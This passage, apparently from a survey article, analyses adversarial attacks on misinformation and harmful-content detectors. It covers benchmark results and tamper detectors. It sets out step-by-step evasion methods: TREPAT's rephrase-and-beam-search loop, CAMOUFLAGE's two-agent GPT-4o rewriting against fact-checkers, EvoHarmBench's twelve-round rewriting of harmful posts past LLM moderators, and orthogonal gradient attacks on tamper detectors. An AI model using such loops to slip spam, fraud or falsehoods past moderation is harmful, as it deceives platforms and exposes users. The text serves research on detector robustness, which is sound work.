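The human check covers only texts that had already changed the detector's decision, so it doesn't show how many attacks succeed overall. A team could keep the meaning every time and still rarely fool the detector. For a rough estimate, which the organisers did not publish, one can multiply each team's success rate against the detector by the share of its sampled successes that kept the meaning:

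| Team | BODEGA score here | Decision changed | Meaning kept | Both (estimate) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% | 201 |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% | 91 |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% | 43 |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% | 118 |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% | not reported |
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% | 499 |

The two teams with the highest scores on the RoBERTa fact-checking detector have the lowest combined rates. All the figures are for this detector, so the reversal is not just the result of comparing a 15-part average with one task. Even by the stricter measure, three teams succeed on at least half the texts, so the detector isn't safe. Among the teams that reported their queries, TextTrojaners used the most and had the lowest combined rate.

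The estimate is too rough to show whether MMU_NLP or TurQUaz did better. With samples of 100, chance alone could shift TurQUaz's 62% by about ten percentage points. The annotators also disagreed fairly often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between 7% and 99%. The rates also include true claims that the detector came to reject, so the rate for false claims alone could differ.

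### Why the ranking reversed

This is partly because the score depends heavily on evasion. SINAI failed to change this detector's decision on half the texts, which alone limited its score here to about 0.5. Teams that always changed the decision could lose a fair amount of similarity and still score higher.

The similarity measures barely reflected the loss of meaning. On this detector, TextTrojaners' texts had an average semantic similarity of 0.84, but people judged that only 7% of them kept the meaning. MMU_NLP's texts had a lower average, 0.78, yet people judged that 96% of them kept it.

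BODEGA makes this worse for fact-checking texts by comparing the evidence and the claim separately and averaging the two results. If an attack changes the year in a claim and leaves the evidence alone, BLEURT might give the altered claim 0.6 and the unchanged evidence 1, for an average of 0.8. Changing one digit in a text of 257 characters, the average length for this task, gives a character similarity of more than 0.99. The final score is then about 0.8, even though the claim's meaning has changed.

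Changing a fact can be the easiest way to change the detector's decision, as when BERT-ATTACK changed the year given for *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. The organisers looked at OpenFact's texts and found changes to key details such as times and places.

Of the texts sampled from the team TextTrojaners, 63% had changed meaning and 30% made no sense. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), by team members Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, explains what went wrong. Their attack, BeamAttack, gets its replacements from a language model, as BERT-ATTACK does, and the model can return an opposite or something absurd. In one example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". BeamAttack can also delete words, which Fazla and colleagues suspect caused many of the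 nonsensical sentences.

The search favours whichever replacement moves the detector's score most. Across all the tasks, it used "facts" as a replacement 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times. If several altered texts evade the detector, BeamAttack keeps the one that BLEURT rates as most similar to the original. BODEGA also uses BLEURT to score the result, so the attack may partly be selecting for BLEURT's mistakes. The 2025 version changed the detector's decision on 97% of texts across the benchmark, but Fazla and colleagues did not repeat the human check with it.

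Swapping letters for lookalikes avoids these problems because the reader can still recognise the original word. The annotators saw both versions side by side with the differences highlighted, so they could judge whether the meaning was the same, but not whether an ordinary reader would notice the odd letters. The organisers therefore go further than the evidence when they conclude from SINAI's 99% that such swaps can "deceive the annotator's eye". They also point out that readers may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted.

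SINAI's method was also less effective on other tasks. Against the RoBERTa detectors, it changed the decision on 10% of rumour threads, 18% of COVID-19 tweets, 31% of propaganda sentences and 41% of news articles. Replacing words probably harms the message less in a long article than in a one-sentence claim, judging by the reading of BERT-ATTACK's best examples. OpenFact's 11% therefore isn't necessarily its rate for all misinformation.

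### Counting only the claims that survive

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, built a stricter automatic test of whether a false claim keeps its meaning when the text is altered. They used claims from FEVER, the collection behind BODEGA's fact-checking task. Their program breaks each claim into a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates, amounts and negations. It counts an evasion only if the altered text still implies all of these parts.

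One example is the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* came out in 2010; according to the evidence, it came out in 2007. Two rewrites of the claim got past the detector. The test counts the one that kept 2010 but rejects the one that changed the date to 2007, because it no longer made the false claim.

The rewrites came from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, which worked in five styles and had no feedback from the detector. Cen and colleagues compared three ways of counting successes: all evasions, only those that pass an ordinary similarity filter, and only those that keep the false claim. Some of the largest differences were:

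| Style of rewriting | Model | Detector | All evasions | Similar enough | False claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out details | Mistral-7B | Gemma | 78.40% | 32.00% | 0.27% |
| Leaving out details | GPT-4.1 | Gemma | 41.07% | 40.27% | 2.13% |
| More complex wording | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 15.11% |
| More complex wording | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 51.66% |

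In the most extreme case, 294 of 375 claims got past the detector, but only one of those was still the original false claim. The rewriting style used there removes or weakens details, so it was likely to damage the claim. The similarity filter would have let many of these failures through. With GPT-4.1, it removed only 3 of the 146 evasions that had lost the claim.

In the last two rows, the stricter count also changes which attack looks more dangerous. Mistral-7B evades BERT far more often, but GPT-4.1 gets over three times as many false claims past it intact. More than half of GPT-4.1's attempts both evaded detection and preserved the claim, so attacks that keep the message are possible even in fact-checking.

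The test matched human judgments on 87.5% of 400 hand-checked pairs, but the judges rejected about a fifth of the rewrites it had accepted. It probably still overcounts successes somewhat, though far less than the usual method does.

Cen and colleagues also took 40 rewrites that had evaded a detector but lost the claim, and asked GPT-4.1 to restore the original meaning with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the test, but only 9 still evaded the detector. Most of these rewrites therefore seem to have evaded the detector because they dropped or changed the false claim, although the repair may also have undone other changes that helped.

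### From the benchmark to a platform

InCrediblAE kept BODEGA's rules, which let attackers see the detector's scores and make unlimited queries. TextTrojaners averaged more than 15,000 queries per rumour thread against the RoBERTa detector. When Przybyła and colleagues reran the benchmark with a limit of 50 queries per text, BERT-ATTACK's success rate against BERT on news articles fell from 96% to zero.

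They deliberately kept the visible scores. A company can use a method that needs scores to test its own detector, but outsiders can't easily use it.

The detectors are also dated. BERT and RoBERTa are from 2018 and 2019, and the newest, Gemma, is from 2024 and small by current standards. This matters most for the attacks that kept the message best, which in InCrediblAE relied largely on changing characters and were tested only on the three older kinds of detector. DeepWordBug's typos hardly worked on the larger Gemma in BODEGA, so newer detectors may resist lookalike letters too. But a typo and a lookalike letter are different changes, and neither benchmark tested SINAI's method on Gemma.

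## What changes when large language models rewrite the message or moderate it?

Most of the attacks so far keep the original text and replace a few words or characters. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can instead rewrite the whole message in different words. Platforms have also started to use LLMs as detectors, so the attacker and the platform may now rely on the same kind of model.

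### Outside the norm ball

All the inputs within a budget ε of the original form a *norm ball* around it. If the attacker makes only small edits, the ball describes fairly well what they can do. It doesn't describe a full rewrite, because a sentence can keep its meaning while sharing hardly any words with the original:

| New sentence | Word edits from "The film starts at nine" | Message |
|---|---|---|
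| "The film starts at five" | 1 | changed |
| "Nine is when the movie begins" | 6 | kept |
| "Our bakery sells fresh bread daily" | 6 | lost |

An edit budget of five words excludes the rewrite but allows a version with the wrong time. A budget of six words allows the rewrite, but it also allows every other sentence of up to six words, because the edit distance between two texts is never more than the length of the longer one.

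Real attacks change the text about as much. Bethany and colleagues used their attack, CAMOUFLAGE, on political claims averaging 103 characters. The rewrites that fooled a fact-checking system differed from the originals by an average of 70 to 86 character edits, depending on the system. But they scored about 0.84 to 0.86 on BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts and is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of such attacks, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, that the attacks increasingly separate the deceptive meaning from the surface cues that detectors can pick up.

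The non-detection constraint and message preservation still apply to the rewritten text x′, however far it is from x. Attackers use a similarity score m to stand in for the reader's judgement and set a minimum τ:

minimise s(x′) subject to m(x, x′) ≥ τ

This is the budgeted form of the problem, with a minimum similarity in place of a maximum size.

*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this form to a related task, evading detectors of AI-written text. A plain paraphrase met the minimum BERTScore (a measure of how well meaning is kept) of 0.85 but evaded the detector only 3% of the time. A rewriting model trained only to evade succeeded 89.5% of the time, but its texts fell below the minimum. Training the model to stay above the minimum as well lowered its success rate by 17 percentage points, to 72.5%.

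Plain paraphrasing doesn't reduce the accuracy of misinformation detectors much either. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase true and false news without feedback from a detector. On a collection of COVID-19 news, the accuracy of a BERT detector fell from 93.0% to between 87.7% and 92.2%, depending on the paraphrasing model. On political statements with six possible truth ratings, they found no consistent pattern.

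Das and Dodge also found paraphrases that shifted the sentiment of a story despite a high BERTScore. A minimum BERTScore therefore doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase preserves the message. Changes in sentiment may also confuse detectors, and some researchers train detectors to withstand them.

### Fifty queries

Rewriting works much better when the attacker can see the detector's response and try again, but each new attempt requires another query. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested older word- and character-level attacks on Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. The attacks succeeded 79% to 92% of the time but needed an average of 139 to 598 queries per text.

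Social networks don't publish their submission limits. Przybyła and colleagues put them at between 10 and 100 posts a day and usually allow 50 queries per text in their tests of TREPAT, an attack that Przybyła and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025. TREPAT works as follows:

1. Split the text into fragments, such as sentences or long phrases.
2. Ask an LLM to rephrase each fragment.
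3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and break the difference into small, separate changes.
4. Combine these changes in a beam search that keeps the five best versions, until the decision changes or the queries run out.

Suppose the LLM rephrases "The new bakery sells cheap bread" as "The recently opened bakery offers inexpensive bread". It has made three changes: "new" to "recently opened", "sells" to "offers" and "cheap" to "inexpensive". TREPAT can try each change alone or combine them, which gives seven possible versions. If "offers" alone gets the sentence past the detector, the other words can stay the same.

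A simpler version of TREPAT skips the third step and uses the rephrasings whole. The table shows how often both versions changed the decision of a BERT detector within 50 queries, compared with BERT-ATTACK:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Fact-checking | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
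| Hyperpartisan news | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-ATTACK fails on news because the articles average 709 words, so it uses up its 50 queries ranking words before it can change any. TREPAT tests a possible solution with its first query. TREPAT's advantage shrinks as the query limit rises, and at 250 queries an attack designed for unlimited queries does better.

Splitting the rephrasings into small changes lowers the success rate on every task but keeps more of the original meaning. On propaganda, average semantic similarity was 0.54 for whole rephrasings and 0.71 for small changes. Whole rephrasings therefore had the lowest BODEGA score of the attacks on this task, even though they changed the decision most often.

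Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best older attack, in cases where both had succeeded. When the linguists had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% of cases for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for news. They rated its style less favourably, and for fact-checking they found the older attack's language more natural in 60% of cases.

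These percentages only show how often one text was preferred to another. Both texts may have lost the message, so a 66% preference on fact-checking doesn't mean that two-thirds of TREPAT's false claims survived. Only 41 of the 350 comparisons were of rumours and 44 of news, so the figures for those tasks are less certain.

The LLMs replaced crude or sensitive wording, which is common in discussions around misinformation, with euphemisms. The softened versions were often too different from the original to be useful.

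TREPAT also relies on seeing the detector's score after every query, as BODEGA's rules allow.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

CAMOUFLAGE attacks evidence-based fact-checkers, which search for evidence about a claim and then judge whether the evidence supports it. It doesn't use the fact-checker's scores and needs at most ten queries per claim. Rewriting a claim can make the fact-checker retrieve the wrong evidence or misjudge whether the right evidence supports the claim.

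In tests by Bethany and colleagues, one GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim and the fact-checker labels the result "true" or "false". Separate checks test whether the rewrite keeps the meaning and reads naturally. If anything fails, a second GPT-4o agent uses the earlier attempts to adjust the first agent's instructions.

They tested the attack on 500 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, most of them false. The success rates cover only claims that the system originally judged correctly:

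| Fact-checker | Best older attack | CAMOUFLAGE | CAMOUFLAGE after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

CAMOUFLAGE's average success rate was 46.92% across four systems, but only about 30% without ClaimBuster, one of the earliest automated fact-checkers. ClaimBuster often returned a verdict of insufficient information for rewritten claims, which Bethany and colleagues count as a wrong answer. That verdict would help an evader on a platform that flags only claims it finds false, but not on one that sends uncertain claims to a reviewer.

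The comparison with older attacks is uneven, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge, because the older attacks need scores and so had to be tuned on a substitute detector, while CAMOUFLAGE got feedback from the real target. Most of CAMOUFLAGE's success came from rewriting and retrying, since its average success rate was still about 41% without the second agent.

Three people judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims to help set the limits for the similarity checks. With these limits, the checks accepted no rewrite that the three people had rejected. But the limits were chosen using the same 200 pairs, so this result doesn't measure how many bad rewrites the checks would accept for new claims.

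The rewrites also may not always have preserved the message, since successful ones tended to express more uncertainty than the originals. If "the bakery has closed" becomes "the bakery may have closed", a fact-checker could be right to stop calling the claim false.

The last column of the table shows a defence. The successful rewrites were harder to read than the originals, so Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o put each claim into simpler words before the fact-checker saw it. This reduced the success rates by 40% to 65%. But they tested the defence on rewrites made for the undefended systems, and an attacker who could query the defended version might find rewrites that still work.

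A platform can also compare a post's meaning with that of known false claims. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) present a detector that uses embeddings to find the closest match in a database of false headlines, then asks an LLM whether the post repeats it. They report that this works even when the claim has been expanded or translated. All the false claims in their test came from headlines in the database, so the method offers no such protection against new falsehoods.

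### When the detector is a language model

Perspective, the target of the hate-speech attacks above, will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes it as part of a broader shift to moderation by generative LLMs. At Meta, such models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

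Meta says its newer systems can understand regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. But the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, write that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

LLMs seem to resist the smaller changes well. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An attack that made typos, swapped synonyms and paraphrased without guidance succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on any of their five datasets. Two other attacks used an LLM to rewrite each text over up to eight rounds, with feedback on whether GPT-4o still flagged it. These succeeded between 25% and 97% of the time, with rates of 63% and 65% for fake news.

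The attacks cost between 1.5 and 7 cents per text, so price would hardly stop anyone. Some of the successes may not be real, though, because Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores in the same study to texts that contained only fragments of the original.

### Twelve rounds against leading models

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest test of recent LLMs as detectors. The team collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts fall into five categories, none of which is misinformation: advertising or luring users to other sites, promoting gambling or fraud, abuse, pornography and spam. The people who wrote the posts had disguised them, and the platforms had let them through until users reported them.

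Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with a similar message and disguise. The attack looks for one way of rewriting that works for a whole cluster:

1. An LLM rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The detector decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model scores from 0 to 1 how recognisable the original harmful intent still is.
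4. Another model reads these results and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

The loop runs for twelve rounds. The rewriting, comparison and strategy models are all DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A rewrite counts as a success only if it passes the detector and its intent score is at least 0.5.

Suppose a cluster contains four adverts for cupcakes. After rewriting, the filter blocks one and passes three, which have intent scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The success rate is 50%, because one advert was blocked and the one that scored 0.3 no longer makes the offer clear enough.

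For comparison, Jian and colleagues also submitted each post once, exactly as its author had written it, and measured how many the detector missed:

| Detector | Original posts, one attempt | After twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
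| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

A test with fixed posts would therefore have found less than half of the failures. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. On average, abuse got past the detectors least often (62.5%) and pornographic content most often (91.7%).

The rewrites also worked on detectors they had not been optimised against. Jian and colleagues optimised rewrites against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them to the other two. These rewrites succeeded 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% against the original target.

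### How far to trust the 80.3%

The posts had already escaped moderation once, so they are harder to detect than ordinary harmful posts, and the 38.4% miss rate doesn't measure how often these models miss harmful content in general. The rise to 80.3% is more informative because both rates come from the same posts, before and after rewriting.

A model also classifies whether the harmful intent is still readable. To check its labels, people read 438 rewrites that had passed a detector. They recognised the intent in 228 of the 272 rewrites labelled readable (83.8%), but also in 128 of the 166 labelled unreadable. Jian and colleagues conclude that the published success rates are a lower bound.

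That isn't certain, because it depends on how many rewrites passed the detector but failed the readability check. If only 83.8% of the counted successes are real, the average falls from 80.3% to about 67%. Adding back the readable texts that the model wrongly rejected could raise it to at most about 82%. These estimates are rough because the human check pooled results from all the detectors, but even 67% is far above 38.4%.

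The attacker in this test sees the detector's reasons for its decisions, which a normal user would not. It also needs a capable rewriting model that will carry out the request. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran the attack, 39.9% with the smaller Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. In 79% of cases, GPT-5.5 refused, returned a warning or wrote a version that followed the rules.

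Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting them with Qwen3-32B hardly helped them evade detection, and rewriting them with GPT-5.5 was less effective than leaving them unchanged. Each rewriting model also scored readability itself, so stricter scoring by one of them may explain part of the difference.

The results also depend on the detectors' instructions. For adverts, the detectors are instructed to avoid blocking too much and to let a post through if the evidence is insufficient, which works much like a high threshold. These instructions can't explain the whole rise from 38.4% to 80.3%, because they were the same in both tests. With stricter instructions, the detectors would probably catch more of the rewrites, but they might also raise more false alarms on harmless posts, which EvoHarmBench doesn't measure.

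The companies behind the three models that were hardest to evade have all since released newer ones, which may do better. The 73% rates therefore describe the models that Jian and colleagues tested, not the best available now. Results could also differ in other languages, since many of the disguises depend on features of written Chinese.

### Training small models on moderation data

A platform that can't afford to run a leading LLM on every post might train a small one on its own moderation decisions. Jian and colleagues tried this with three small open models, using 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform. Experts had labelled half of them harmful and half harmless, and the posts covered the same five categories as the benchmark.

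| Small model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

The training made one model slightly harder to evade and didn't help the other two. For Qwen3-4B, the evasion success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0% on pornographic content but rose slightly on adverts, spam and gambling.

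The training posts were a fixed set, so the models never saw rewrites made in response to their own decisions. Several members of the team also worked on *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a safety model built to recognise content that people have altered to evade detection. That model was not among the thirteen tested in EvoHarmBench.

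## Can a second detector catch the altered content?

A platform can keep its content detector unchanged and run a tamper detector alongside it. If the tamper detector flags a post, the platform can hold the post back or send it to a moderator. This could work because attack programs often leave traces. For example, they choose odd words, and many stop as soon as the content detector's decision changes.

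### What tamper detectors look for

One sign of altered text is rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that attacks removed from film reviews with their replacements. When PWWS attacked long reviews, a typical removed word occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, while a typical replacement occurred about 150 times, even excluding replacements that never occurred there.

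Their tamper detector reverses such swaps and measures the effect:

1. Mark every word that is rarer in the training data than a chosen limit.
2. For each marked word, collect synonyms from WordNet and neighbours from an embedding space. Put in the most common one if it is more common than the marked word.
3. Run the classifier on both versions and compare its confidence in the label it gave the submitted text.
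4. Flag the text if that confidence falls by more than a set amount.

In one example, a RoBERTa classifier labeled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" a positive review with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier then labeled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The tamper detector put the original words back, which restored the positive label. The drop in confidence in "negative" from 56.3% to 0.1% was a clear sign of tampering.

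On long film reviews, the method caught 76.4% of PWWS's successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On single sentences from reviews, it caught 65.6% and wrongly flagged 11.4%.

Another approach is to remove each word in turn and see how the content detector's scores shift, as in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022). Removing any one word from an ordinary text usually leaves the label unchanged, but removing a word that an attacker put in often restores the original label. A small classifier learns to recognise this pattern. The drawback is that the platform has to run its content detector once per word.

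Other methods measure density in embedding space. As *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) describes, they score how similar a text's embedding is to those of the training texts, then apply a threshold. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training texts vary little. An altered text may lie in a sparse region even if all its words are common.

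Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a language model that has already learned to spot swapped words. They mask the five most suspicious tokens and measure how far the classifier's confidence moves, which takes only two queries. The table shows how many altered news stories each approach caught in their tests when it wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones:

| What the method looks for | TextFooler | BAE |
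|---|---|---|
| Text that a language model finds improbable | 69.5% | 23.0% |
| Rare words | 82.4% | 65.0% |
| Low density in embedding space | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Score shifts after removing single words | 96.5% | 91.4% |
| Words that look swapped in (RTD-Guard) | 97.5% | 98.1% |

These rates are high, but the attacks only swapped or inserted words and weren't designed to evade a tamper detector. Zhu and colleagues leave out whole-sentence rewriting because of its low success rates and poor similarity to the original. But the recent LLM attacks on misinformation and harmful-content detectors often succeed by rewriting, and a fluent rewrite may contain no word that looks out of place.

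Some tamper detectors also depend on the attack stopping early. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, found that a leading density method mostly caught texts close to the classifier's decision boundary. They then let the attacks continue until the classifier was confident in its wrong label (usually at least 90%), which has an effect like adding a large safety margin. Against these texts, the density method's results correspond to catching roughly 20% to 35% at a 10% false-alarm rate.

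Yin and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, by which they mean a coin toss. Flagging 10% of texts at random would catch only 10% of the altered ones. Still, the attacker gains a lot with little effect on how well the meaning survives. For short film reviews, the average human rating of how well it survived fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 on a five-point scale.

The paper's own method, ADDMU, held up much better. It measures how much the classifier's output varies when random words are missing or random parts of the network are switched off. But the longer attacks were designed only to produce a confident wrong label, not low variation, so they didn't test whether an attacker could evade ADDMU on purpose.

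### Cleaning the text first

Text *normalisation* is simpler. The platform converts each post to a standard form before running the content detector, for example by correcting spelling and replacing lookalike characters. If the baking club's filter turns "fr3e cupc4kes" back into "free cupcakes", it can count the word "free" again. Zhu and colleagues write that spell-checkers often filter out typos easily.

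The rare-word method can also serve as normalisation if the platform keeps the label the classifier gives the text after substitution. PWWS lowered a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on long film reviews to 41.0%, and replacing rare words raised it to 75.4%. On unaltered texts, the replacements lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for long reviews and 1.8 points for single sentences. The loss could be larger in fact-checking, where replacing a rare word may change the claim.

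Normalisation doesn't produce a separate tampering flag, so moderators have no extra queue to check. The attacker still faces only one non-detection constraint, s(N(x + δ)) ≤ t, where N is the cleaning step. Edits that N reverses don't help the attacker, who can look for edits that survive it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed this with images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Blurring each image before classification defeated 80% of attacks by an attacker unaware of the blur. When they treated the blur as another layer of the network and attacked the combined network, they didn't need larger changes than before.

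### A second non-detection constraint

A separate tamper detector adds a constraint. If g is its score and u its threshold, the attacker needs both s(x + δ) ≤ t and g(x + δ) ≤ u.

In the linear example, the detector had weights of 3 for sales talk and −4 for baking talk, and the baking advert scored 2 above the threshold. The smallest L2 change that got the advert past the detector was (−0.24, 0.32), with a length of 0.40. Suppose the club adds a tamper detector that flags any increase of more than 0.2 in baking talk. To keep the example simple, this tamper detector can compare the post with the original, which a real one doesn't have.

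The old solution now fails because it adds 0.32 of baking talk, and the limit is 0.2. Adding 0.2 lowers the score by 0.8, so the advertiser must cut sales talk by 0.4 to lower it by the remaining 1.2. The smallest change that evades detection is therefore (−0.40, 0.20), and its length is √(0.16 + 0.04), or about 0.447.

Evasion now requires a change that is 12% larger in L2. The same change is also the smallest that works in the other two norms, where the required size rises by 20% (L1) and 40% (L∞). The tamper detector would stop an advertiser with an L2 budget of 0.42, but not one with a budget of 0.45. To stop the attack at any budget, the club would also have to limit how far sales talk can fall. If it flagged any drop of more than 0.3, the advertiser could lower the score by at most 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, which isn't enough to evade detection. But each extra limit would probably also flag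 more honest posts.

### Attackers who know about the tamper detector

An *adaptive attack* is designed to beat a particular defence. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to defeat all ten image-tampering detectors they tested.

One of these, a network with an extra class for altered pictures, caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When the attacker had full access, the attack always succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. An attacker who knew the method but had to train a copy on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

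Two methods related to those for text did better on digits. A density method raised the average change needed to evade detection to 3.81, and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network raised it to 3.68. People start to notice changes of that size. On small colour photographs, the density method was useless because 80% of altered pictures had a higher density score than their originals. The random method made the necessary change about five times larger on these photographs, but people still couldn't see it.

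The first adaptive attack on the random method failed, and the tamper detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. After a change to the objective made it easier for the search to optimize, 98% of attacks succeeded.

Adaptive attacks are hard to design partly because the attacker must lower two scores. The usual approach is to minimise a weighted sum of them, s + λg. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) describes how this can waste the budget by pushing one score far below its threshold while the other is still too high. The two gradients can also point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step undoes the last.

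The attack modifies projected gradient descent to work on one score at a time, removing the part of each step that would affect the other score. In the baking example, the advert at (−0.24, 0.32) passes the content filter but triggers the tamper detector. Simply cutting baking talk by 0.12 gets the advert past the tamper detector, but raises the content score by 0.48, so the content filter flags it again.

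The gradient of the tamper score is (0, 1). Its component along the content gradient, (3, −4), is (−0.48, 0.64), and subtracting that leaves (0.48, 0.36). Moving against this direction doesn't change the content score, since 3 × 0.48 − 4 × 0.36 = 0. The advertiser moves a third of this vector's length, by (−0.16, −0.12), and arrives at (−0.40, 0.20), the smallest change that evades both detectors.

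Bryniarski and colleagues tested this attack, and a simpler version without the subtraction, on four tamper detectors for pictures that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the better result of the two at an L∞ budget of 0.01, with the tamper detectors set to wrongly flag 5% of unaltered pictures:

| What the tamper detector looks for | Success rate in earlier tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|
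| Decoy patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% |
| Unusual activity inside the network | at most 13% | 83% |
| Predictions that are unstable near a curved boundary | at most 9% | 93% |
| Disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

At a budget of 0.031, all four rates were 100%. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) responds to such attacks by training the tamper detector on examples designed to fool it.

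The attacker in these tests had full access to both models and could change pixels by tiny amounts, so the results don't carry over directly to text, where there is less evidence. Mozes and colleagues briefly tried limiting attacks to replacements as common as the original words, which would hide the trace their method relies on. This left the attacker fewer words to choose from and made the attacks much weaker. A tamper detector can help even when the attacker evades it, because evading it rules out the most effective changes. On a related task, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports that its detector performed clearly worse under adaptive attacks, and that training on simple paraphrases made it more robust.

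### Is detecting tampering easier than classifying correctly?

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered post is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems.

The proof treats the content detector and tamper detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it as tampered. The system is robust at distance ε around an original x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From such a system, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

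1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something it doesn't reject, and use the label of that.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search must find an input that the system doesn't reject, because x itself is one and is within ε/2 of the altered input. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x. The system is robust at that distance and hasn't rejected the input it found, so the label it gives that input must be correct.

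The argument works for any proper distance, including edit distance. If a system withstands four character edits, the new classifier withstands two. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search used in the proof can require too much computation to be practical. In a 100-character post with a 70-character alphabet, there are about 24 million ways to substitute exactly two characters, and the number grows rapidly with each further edit. For a neural network with continuous inputs, the search is generally intractable. The proof therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier. It also doesn't show that practical tamper detection is impossible, since an efficient tamper detector could exist even where no efficient classifier is equally robust. Nor does it rule out a tamper detector that only catches common, careless attacks,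 which may still be worth having.

The proof rules out a tamper detector that is robust to every change within ε when no classifier, however slow, is robust at ε/2. It can therefore be used to check published claims. For one tamper detector for small colour photographs, the reported results implied 75% accuracy under any L2 change of up to 2.9. By the proof, a slow classifier would then have 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed only 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published tamper detectors and found that 12 implied a similar breakthrough in robust classification, which none of their papers claimed. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, so stronger attacks would probably break them.

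### Triggering the tamper detector on purpose

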